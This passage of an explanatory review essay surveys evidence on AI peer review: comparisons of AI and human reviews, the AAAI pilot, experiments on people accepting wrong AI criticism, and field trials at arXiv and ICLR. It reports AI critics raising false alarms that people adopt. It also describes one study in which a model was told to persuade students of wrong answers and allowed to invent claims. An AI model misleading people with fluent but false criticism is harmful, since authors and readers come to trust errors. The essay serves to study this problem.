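The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper on how galaxies' chemical composition relates to their mass. The AI objected that the paper's simulations agreed with observations only if one mixed different calibrations of the measurements. Torrey thought the claimed match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and he did not consider it an error. He added that the AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which specialists generally avoid because each one has known uncertainties. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, as he is an author of another paper that criticizes its claim.

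Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that experts could spot them quickly. Torrey looked at only a few, all from papers he knew, so his verdicts can't be used to estimate the precision of the whole list. In the example, the AI treated a debatable scientific judgment as a mistake, and recognizing that took someone who knew how astronomers use the calibrations. A second pass by the same model may not remove this type of false alarm.

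Bulk screening works better when every error the AI flags has to come with evidence. Gehrunger's search, described in Proofs and Prompts, did this by looking for counterexamples, but few claims in astrophysics can be refuted by counterexample. A screening project in astrophysics needs specialists to check at least a random sample of its flags before it announces a total, because publishing a false flag means accusing named researchers of a mistake they did not make.

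## Are AI reviews better than expert human reviews?

A good referee finds errors, decides which problems matter most, suggests other work to read and helps the author explain the argument. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared an AI with well-paid experts on all of this work, and the AI did better on every measure it used.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers. The service pays reviewers well and tells them that good work may lead to another paid assignment. Reviewers must read the entire paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study used 124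 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, because ten manuscripts had two reviewers.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. The custom prompt instructed it to start with the two or three most important problems and to cite only works it had found.

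GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the tuned reviews with the human ones. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order.

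GPT-5.5 also rated the reviews from 0 to 10, and 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) gives averages of 8.7 for the AI and 6.0 for the humans. The AI won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, and 92% of those on theory, framing and communication. Without web search, it won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. On figures and tables, the human reviews averaged 2.95, and many didn't mention the figures. The ratings partly measure how much a review covers, since a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with the figures, and so didn't mention them, could get a low rating.

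Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each without knowing who had written the reviews, and chose the AI's in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so its 87% agreement with the editors reflects the same result. 新智元 finds it telling that the editors agreed with each other less often (80%), but editors who each chose the AI review 87% of the time would agree on only about 77% of pairs if they picked their exceptions at random.

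### Could length, style or memory explain the result?

King and Worthington tested several other explanations. 新智元 reports most of the results below, and the last is from *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews were longer | Keep only the 44 pairs of similar length | The AI won all 44 |
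| GPT-5.5 prefers AI prose | Have Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style, with the same points | No human review won, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Some of the human reviewers were weak | Take the top-rated 40% of human reviews, then the 28 pairs with the closest match | No human review won |
| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Compare ratings of its matched reviews by the manuscript's age | 8.2 for 2022 and earlier, 8.1 for 2025 and 2026 |
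| The result depends on one reviewer and one judge | Let Claude and GPT swap roles, in 416 comparisons | The AI won more than 90% |
| GPT-5.5 couldn't tell whether the criticism fitted the paper | Give it the manuscript too | It preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs |

These checks make it unlikely that length or wording explains the result. They don't rule out that AI models tend to favor the same topics in a review, because a model was the judge in every check and rewriting a human review changes its style but not its topics. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a model produced the areas of comparison and that nobody checked them against a list made by people. He adds that almost all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have specialized in the papers' subjects. He still considers the study careful in most respects, and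 he uses AI to review his own drafts.

The editors' choices best address the worry about AI judges. However, the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism was clear and plausible but not whether it was true.

### What counts as an incorrect claim

To test accuracy, King and Worthington split the reviews into separate claims about the manuscript and had a model check each one against the text, with the sources of the claims hidden. A reviewer would be wrong, for example, to complain that a paper has no robustness checks when section 5 reports them. The model marked human reviewers' claims as wrong in 152 of 956 assessments (15.9%) and Claude's in 57 of 1,039 (5.5%). People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude's claims as errors.

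This is strong evidence that the AI misread papers less often than the experts did, but not that 94.5% of its criticisms were right. The check counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, and claims that the model could not verify stayed in the total. A criticism such as "The sample is too small to support the conclusion" may be bad without contradicting anything in the paper. Misreadings were common enough to matter to an author, since 37% of the AI reviews contained at least one, compared with 64% of the human reviews.

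The check covered Claude's matched reviews, not the tuned ones that won almost every pair. For the tuned reviews, King and Worthington looked up 651 cited works and found that all of them existed. In a sample of 100 citations whose relevance they could judge, 99 fitted the point Claude was making.

King and Worthington disclose that they helped create rapidPeer and still run it. This conflict of interest would give them a reason to favour the human reviewers, so it doesn't undermine their result. They also say that they did not measure whether revisions improved the papers, or how switching to AI reviews would affect a field as a whole.

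### AI reviews for a whole conference

The AAAI pilot tested AI reviews under real conditions, with ordinary unpaid referees for comparison. Biswas and colleagues report that all 22,977 papers sent for full review received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside at least two human ones. The system, which worked in stages, produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

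1. It converted each PDF to text and kept both versions for the later stages.
2. It examined the paper's story (the problem and how the paper sets it up), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, one after another. The model could run Python code when it checked evaluations and correctness, and could search the web when it checked significance.
3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
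4. It criticized its own draft, looking for unsupported claims, missing details and contradictions with the paper.
5. It revised the draft. Another automated check then looked for problems such as revealed author names, and a person inspected the reviews that it picked out.

To test this system, the team had a model plant 783 weaknesses in papers that the conference had accepted the year before.

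| Type of weakness | Recall, single prompt | Recall, full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the significance weaknesses, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%, so the system dropped some findings when it put the review together. The benchmark shows that several stages work better than one prompt, but not whether the system beats human referees, because none of them reviewed the altered papers.

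The comparison between AI and human reviews comes from a survey of authors, referees and the senior members who oversaw the reviewing. Each of the 5,834 responses rated one review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives their five largest leads and the three criteria on which they did worse.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
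|---|---|
| It identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| It suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| It suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| It is thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasizes minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| It contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| It makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

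Respondents therefore thought the AI was better at finding technical errors and also more likely to make them. CriticGPT's longer critiques had likewise found more errors and made more. In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

People chose whether to answer the survey, and they knew which reviews were the AI's. Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, so they rated the AI reviews of at most 2.5% of the papers. They also wrote 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, which makes the pooled averages hard to compare. This mix probably doesn't explain the AI's lead, because the lead was larger among authors than among referees. But the AI's reviews carried no scores, so authors whose papers were rejected had no low mark to hold against it and may have rated it more kindly.

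The referees and senior members did not regard the AI as a replacement for human reviewers. About 47% agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

### Why do other comparisons disagree?

Two 2026 studies of medical journals reached opposite conclusions. In the first, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reports with those of human referees on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. The referees' points were more detailed and more varied. The team concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment.

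The second study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to review 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two investigators rewrote all the AI and human reviews in one format to hide their origin, and two editors scored them. The editors gave the AI reviews higher marks on five of seven criteria: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. The study's table also shows a statistically significant lead for the AI on a sixth, understanding of the manuscript, and the team describes this lead as modest. Only politeness showed no clear difference.

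Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. A review can be focused, balanced and conclusive while raising fewer points than another. The cardiology scale also ran only from 0 to 2, and the AI averaged about 1.9 on most criteria, so the editors had little room to distinguish a good review from an excellent one. A broad difference between fields can't explain the disagreement, since both journals are medical.

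A study's conclusions about AI reviewing also depend heavily on which model it tests. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had published that year. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When each article contained one planted flaw, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

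AI reviewers are also not consistently harsh or lenient. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers for manuscripts submitted*, a study of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%, while human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%. The instructions given to the models may explain part of such differences, as they did in the astrophysics tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. A finding about AI reviews therefore applies to a particular model and prompt. The King and Worthington result is the most relevant to a researcher who gives a recent model careful instructions.

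Length can also sway a judge. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers were more than seven times as long as human ones, and its reviews of *Nature Communications* papers more than twice as long. King and Worthington tested for an effect of length. The editors in the cardiology study saw reviews in a common format, but that doesn't remove differences in length.

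### Preferred reviews and true criticism

Most of these studies measure which review readers prefer. The most direct evidence on which review contains more true criticism comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

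GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% overall, and the top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but they scored higher because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The result was closer when the team compared whole reviews. Carnegie Mellon University reports on the project's website that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, so the human did better on slightly more than half.

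This fits the AAAI survey better than it fits King and Worthington's error rates, in which the humans made nearly three times as many incorrect claims. The two studies defined errors differently. The 45 scientists could reject a criticism as bad science, while King and Worthington's check could reject it only if it contradicted the manuscript. Claude Opus 4.8 may also be more accurate than the reviewers in the earlier study.

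Even an AI review with more correct criticism than a human review would miss some of the human's points. In the study of 82 papers, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human had raised, about the same as a second human (25.8%). Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found that up to eight models together still missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised in machine-learning papers. Some of the missed criticisms may have been wrong, but it's unlikely that all of them were.

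It is harder to tell whether the AI's additional points make its reviews better. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) examined 20 computer architecture submissions and found that AI reviewers made an average of 29 comments per paper that no human reviewer had made. The study suggests that many of these may be valid concerns that the human reviewers left out. That is plausible, but an author still has to work out which ones are valid.

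### Which review leads to better science?

A review can score higher on both measures and still help the paper less. Suppose a researcher compares patients at two hospitals and credits a new drug for the better results at one of them. The hospitals measured recovery differently, so the comparison is meaningless. She receives these two reviews (the numbers are made up).

| | Human review | AI review |
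|---|---|---|
| Criticisms | 4 | 15 |
| Correct criticisms | 3 | 13 |
| Mentions that the hospitals measured recovery differently | Yes | No |

Most readers would probably prefer the AI review because it is more thorough, makes more correct criticisms, and has higher precision. But if the researcher follows all its advice, she will publish a clearer and better-referenced paper with a false conclusion, whereas the human review would have stopped her. If the last row were reversed, the AI review would be better on every count, but a preference vote or a count of correct criticisms can't distinguish that case from this one.

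The cardiology study comes closest to measuring an outcome, since it compared each reviewer's recommendation with the journal's final decision. The AI's recommendation matched the decision for 67.5% of manuscripts, and the human majority's recommendation matched it for 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the decision is a poor measure of whether a paper is sound. The human reviewers' reports contributed to the decision, which gave them an advantage, and all 40 articles were eventually published somewhere.

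In the study of computer architecture papers, the researchers suggest that as drafts are revised, the AI raises fewer major weaknesses and more of the concerns that human reviewers raise. The papers could have improved, or their authors could have learned to satisfy the AI. Counting the AI's remaining complaints can't show which happened.

Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, separates helping authors improve a paper from helping editors decide what to publish, and thinks King and Worthington's results apply only to the first. Even there, the results show that judges preferred the AI's feedback, not that it led to better papers. To test that, researchers could randomly assign authors to receive an AI or a human review, let them revise, and have specialists search the revised papers for errors without knowing which review each author received. They would also need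 to check whether the revisions introduced any of those errors.

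## Do people accept AI criticism that is wrong?

People often accept wrong advice from an AI, even when they had the right answer beforehand. This was found in experiments where researchers knew when the AI was wrong, but most of those experiments tested students or online workers on general questions. There appears to be no published experiment in which scientists or referees judged false critiques planted by researchers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists assessed criticisms from real reviews, but their own ratings were the standard of correctness, so the study can't show how often a wrong criticism fooled them.

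The over-reliance rate of authors, meaning the share of wrong flags they accept, is unknown. Researchers could measure it by mixing false flags into a critic's report on an author's own paper and counting how many the author acts on. Existing experiments measure something similar in simpler settings.

### Giving up a correct answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closest to an author's situation, because their participants committed to an answer before the AI challenged it. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received AI advice on five of the questions. For the last one, the researchers used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95%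 on average) and had the AI support the wrong answer. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of the students switched. Of the students who instead saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer as correct, 17% switched.

These rates may overstate the danger from an AI critic. The team instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, whereas a critic isn't instructed to defend its false alarms. The questions were also hard. Similar students in the first two experiments got 49% right, no better than guessing, so some of the confident correct answers were probably luck.

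A short explanation can be enough to mislead people who have not yet settled on an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others, with a short explanation either way.

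In the first experiment, participants who had a chatbot opened it on about half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was correct and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. These two figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

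Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, where someone hands a task to a tool such as a calculator but stays in charge of the reasoning. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider AI a third mode of thinking that now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Automation bias also predicts their results, so this theory isn't needed to explain them.

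The experiments also can't show how carefully people checked the AI's answers. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, whether the person studied the explanation and found it convincing or just copied the answer. The 80% therefore measures over-reliance, and an unknown part of it was deference. It also covers only people who chose to ask the AI, many of whom probably didn't know the answer, whereas an author usually has an answer already when an AI flags a problem in her proof.

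### Do explanations expose mistakes?

An AI critic normally gives reasons for its criticism. Experiments on fact-checking suggest that when the criticism is wrong, bad reasons often make people more likely to accept it instead of helping them spot the error.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each, and a third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false. Two more groups saw other combinations. GPT-3.5's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

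Both kinds of help raised accuracy, from 59% to 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people with the passages. Each group had 16 people, so each of these three figures is based on only about 70 judgments. Participants often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, but some of the quotations, or the reasoning based on them, were wrong. Others said they trusted the AI because they knew nothing about the topic.

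*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger study at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's output mislead people. Online workers checked sentences that Google's Gemini had written. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of about 72 workers each saw different parts of this output, or none of it. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right about 60% of the time.

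| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is estimated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Reasoning and a verdict made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out, though, that the evidence may have been sound in some cases where the verdict was wrong.

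People who saw the confidence score alongside the full output also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong, even though the score was never much above 60% on these sentences. So did people who saw only the verdict and the score. Accuracy was also lower among people who saw the verdict alone, but that difference could be due to chance. The instructions had warned everyone several times that the AI could be misleading.

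Later work has found the same pattern in other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. In Jones and colleagues' comparison, too, a conversation full of arguments misled more than twice as many students as the bare hint did. In their fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

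When people accept wrong AI criticism, it is likely because they treat fluent, detailed reasoning as a sign of competence. This is reasonable with human experts, since someone who can discuss a proof in the right vocabulary usually understands it. But a language model can use the right vocabulary just as easily when the error it describes isn't real.

### The cost of checking

Accepting a flag unchecked can also be a rational way to save time. Suppose that a flag has a probability p of being right, that accepting a wrong one wastes L minutes, and that a check takes c minutes and always gives the right answer. The check is worthwhile if

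c < (1 − p)L.

If a needless change takes three hours and the critic's precision is 48%, checking a criticism first saves time on average as long as the check takes less than 94 minutes. An author who believes the precision is 95% will spend no more than nine minutes checking. Overrating the critic therefore makes her skip checks she should make. She will also skip them if she ignores the harm to other people, such as readers who rely on a theorem she has needlessly weakened.

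Si and colleagues found that people spent about one minute per claim when they had the AI's explanation and two and a half minutes when they had the passages. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones seldom made them suspicious. Average accuracy was almost the same in both groups, but people with explanations made more of their mistakes on claims the AI had got wrong.

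Lack of effort can't fully explain why people accept wrong verdicts, because people in Jain and colleagues' study took longer with every form of help than they did alone.

### Does it help to pay people or show them the answers?

Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), unpaid participants with access to AI advice answered more questions than those without it but were right only about a third as often. The advice must have led some of them to abandon answers they knew or could have worked out. Participants whose pay depended on accuracy asked the AI less often and did better. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of the ratings right, but this didn't reduce over-reliance.

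Shaw and Nave got a larger effect by combining small payments with immediate feedback on each answer. Participants then rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% in the control group. They also did better on puzzles without AI help, so part of the improvement came from trying harder in general.

Jones and colleagues separated feedback from payment, and their results suggest that feedback matters a great deal. Before the final question, the AI gave one group of students four correct answers and another group four wrong ones. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

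| Share who gave up a confident correct answer | After four correct answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust the bad adviser, but they also became very easy to mislead if the AI had a good record. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. An author is usually closer to the students without feedback. She may find out quickly that a counterexample is real. But if she accepts a vague criticism and rewrites a correct paragraph, probably nobody will ever tell her that the criticism was wrong, so she can use a critic for months without learning how reliable it is.

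An author may even accept a flag that she thinks is probably wrong, for fear of defending a mistake. Rejecting a correct flag means publishing an error despite a warning, whereas accepting a false one may add an unnecessary condition to a theorem, which few readers will notice. If the first outcome seems ten times as bad to her, she will accept any flag that she thinks has more than a 9% chance of being right. This motive is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it, because the participants had no reputation to protect.

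### Searching less where the critic found nothing

A wrong criticism at least gives the author something to check, but if the AI misses an error, she may not look for it herself.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 29 developers, 28 of them professionals, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. They reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. Together they did 24 reviews with no help, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written the reviews for the third group themselves, used ChatGPT to reword them and presented them as automatic.

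| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews made the developers' reports longer but didn't help them find more of the planted problems. Two outside developers rated the planted problems most severe (2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3) and the other issues GPT-4 raised least severe (1.6). The developers also saved no time, since they had to read and check the comments. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

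The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. The team didn't score whether each issue was real, so the figure doesn't show how often the developers accepted a wrong one. Many of the issues were probably real but trivial, such as a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear.

More worryingly, the developers who started from GPT-4's review found few of the problems it had missed. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found half. If the developers who started from a review had also found half of the problems it missed, they would have reported about 71% in total. They reported 50%, so they found only about one in seven of the missed problems. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with medians, and the problems GPT-4 missed may also be harder for people to find.

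The developers still searched for issues themselves, adding nearly five of their own per review. But they mostly looked near the lines GPT-4 had commented on, so different developers found similar issues. Those who worked alone looked in more varied places.

This result could have two causes. The comments may have drawn attention to the flagged lines, or the developers may have taken the absence of comments elsewhere as a sign that the rest was fine. Only the second would mean that they deferred to the AI when it made no comment. The developers were not significantly more confident in their reviews when they had GPT-4's help, which is some evidence that the second was not the main cause. A cleaner test would compare people who receive a report with no flags to people who receive no report. GPT-4 found nothing to criticize in only one of the programs, which is too few for this comparison.

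Research on older kinds of automation gives stronger reasons to expect people to defer to an AI when it reports no problem. In the NASA simulator experiment, students with a monitoring aid missed far more of the events the aid failed to report than students without an aid did. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes later work that attributes such lapses to people watching a channel less closely when a machine is already monitoring it. The paper predicts that a doctor will not independently notice a finding that an AI omits, but it bases this on theory, not an experiment.

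The contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but seldom added any, and the economics teams that used ChatGPT found fewer major coding errors than teams without it. Both results are consistent with people searching less for errors when they have AI help, but neither study isolated the cause. But Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which seeing existing review comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

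When a critic finds nothing, it is sensible to search a little less, because the absence of a flag is some evidence that a claim is correct. That evidence is weaker for the kinds of error critics often miss. Litvak found that critics often overlook deleted information, so a report with no flags is little evidence that the paper left nothing out. An author who checks only what the critic checks well will miss the same errors as the critic.

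Convenience can make this problem worse. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at WirelessCar Sweden in which developers used one tool that produced its review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The review that steered attention in Tufano and colleagues' experiment also came at the start.

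### Does expertise protect people?

Most participants in these experiments were not experts, and none were judging their own research. An author knows why she wrote each step and can often check a criticism against knowledge the critic lacks. Jones and colleagues found some support for this advantage, since students were harder to talk out of answers they were more confident in. On the first question they discussed, one they felt sure about, the AI persuaded 84% of students when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they were least sure about, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. So people can partly tell good arguments from bad ones when they know something about the subject, or at least think they do.

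Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. Neither is a measure of expertise in a field.

Practice can improve people's judgment, but bad advice can still mislead them. When Jain and colleagues later drew on the same pool of workers, accuracy without AI help on the difficult sentences had risen from 67% to 74%. Workers who saw the AI fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, scored only 70%. The workers had become much better than the AI at judging these sentences, so following it could lower their accuracy more than before.

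Expertise could also make some false alarms more convincing. Suppose a critic objects that step 4 of a proof swaps a limit and an integral without justification. A beginner might ignore the objection because she doesn't understand it. An expert knows that the swap is valid only under certain conditions and that people often forget to check them, so she may add a condition to her theorem without noticing that a bound on page 3 already justifies the swap. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens often.

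These results also call for caution because the experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, which are well behind current ones. Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms on the same material, but the remaining false alarms may be harder to recognize, because obvious mistakes are the easiest for developers to remove.

Outside the laboratory, professionals reject a lot of AI criticism. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to AI code reviewers, cites earlier research in which 60% to 70% of AI-written comments remained unresolved. This suggests that people don't accept everything an AI tells them, and the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment may have kept more comments because the code wasn't theirs to fix. But the unresolved comments presumably included both correct ones and false alarms, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that developers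 can tell them apart.

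## Do researchers act on AI criticism that is right?

Researchers act on some AI criticism and ignore much of the rest, but nobody has measured how often they ignore criticism that is right. Field studies record whether people posted a new version, edited a review or said they had changed their minds, but don't establish which criticisms were correct. Two of the studies are large randomized experiments, which show what people would have done without the AI.

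### Sending critiques to authors who didn't ask

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, took papers posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024 and split them at random into two groups within each of 150 fields. Authors in one group received an email with a private link to an AI-written review of their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check, while the other group received nothing. The emails went out one to five months after the paper appeared. The team excluded papers that had already changed by then, because the feedback covered only the first version. That left 31,020 papers.

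In the following month, authors who were sent a critique posted 0.044 new versions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the other group. The team reports this as a 12.55% relative increase. The absolute increase is one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 78 across the 15,542 papers whose authors were sent a critique.

The effect was largest for papers that cited few other works.

| Group | Relative increase in revisions |
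|---|---|
| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% |
| Authors with a lower h-index (a measure based on citations) | 20.2% |
| Papers with no contacted author in a country where English is an official language | 19.9% |
| Authors at an earlier career stage | 18.9% |

In the opposite groups, such as well-cited authors, the effect was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI criticism helps most where people have little access to criticism from colleagues. This is plausible, but the evidence that the groups differ is weaker than it looks in the table, because the estimates for highly cited and senior authors are too uncertain to rule out a real effect. Only authors in English-speaking countries showed no sign of one.

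The figure of one extra revision per 200 papers may exaggerate under-reliance, because many authors may never have opened the email and others may have corrected their working draft without posting it within a month. The figure could also overstate the critiques' effect, because the comparison group received no email and a reminder that the paper exists could prompt a revision by itself. The team thinks authors responded to the content, since the extra changes tended to concern substance more than wording, but it calls that pattern only directional. It did not check whether the critiques were right or whether the revisions improved the papers.

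### Criticizing the referees

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built an AI system to criticize referees' reviews at ICLR 2025. It looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. They randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. About an hour after a referee submitted a selected review, the system posted suggestions that only the referee and the conference's program chairs could see. The referee was free to ignore them.

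The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, and referees then revised 26.6% of them. Referees in the control group revised 9.4% of theirs without feedback, so the feedback accounts for about 17 percentage points of the 26.6%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 26.6% excludes reviews on which the system had no comments. Referees adopted about 18% of the suggestions, according to a model that compared the two versions of each review.

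The feedback also made the discussion that followed slightly longer. Authors' replies to referees selected for feedback averaged 855 words, compared with 807 for the control group, and those referees wrote back an average of 116 words, compared with 110. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, although authors may simply have had more requests to answer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

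Most of the suggestions asked referees to be more specific. The system seldom told referees that they had misread the paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the mistake. In one such case, a referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the AI pointed to a table that seemed to answer the question. The referee changed the question to ask about a newer Llama model and a particular dataset. The trial therefore shows that some referees will add detail when an AI asks for it, but it provides much less evidence about whether they accept being told that they are wrong.

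### Useful, but not decisive

Biswas and colleagues report that 13.8% of the referees and senior committee members surveyed in the AAAI-26 pilot agreed that the AI's review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. Yet, as noted earlier, 46.6% credited the AI with finding concerns that a human would have struggled to catch. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32% of them credited the AI with finding such concerns but did not report that its review had changed their view.

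Some of the referees may have relied too little on the AI, but a concern can be correct and hard to spot but still too small to affect the evaluation of a paper. A referee who had already decided to reject a paper would also have no reason to change her mind after reading about another flaw. About half of the referees also thought the AI had missed some points, which is a good reason not to let it decide a paper's evaluation.

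For papers that survived the first round, the survey went out just before authors responded to the reviews, so some referees may have changed their minds later. The committee had more than 28,000 members but gave only 1,434 responses about AI reviews, so the 13.8% figure may not hold for the whole committee.

### Authors who asked for a critique

Authors seem far more willing to act on criticism they request. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gave authors private feedback before the deadlines for STOC, ICML and later NeurIPS. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* quotes one STOC author who said PAT found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages.

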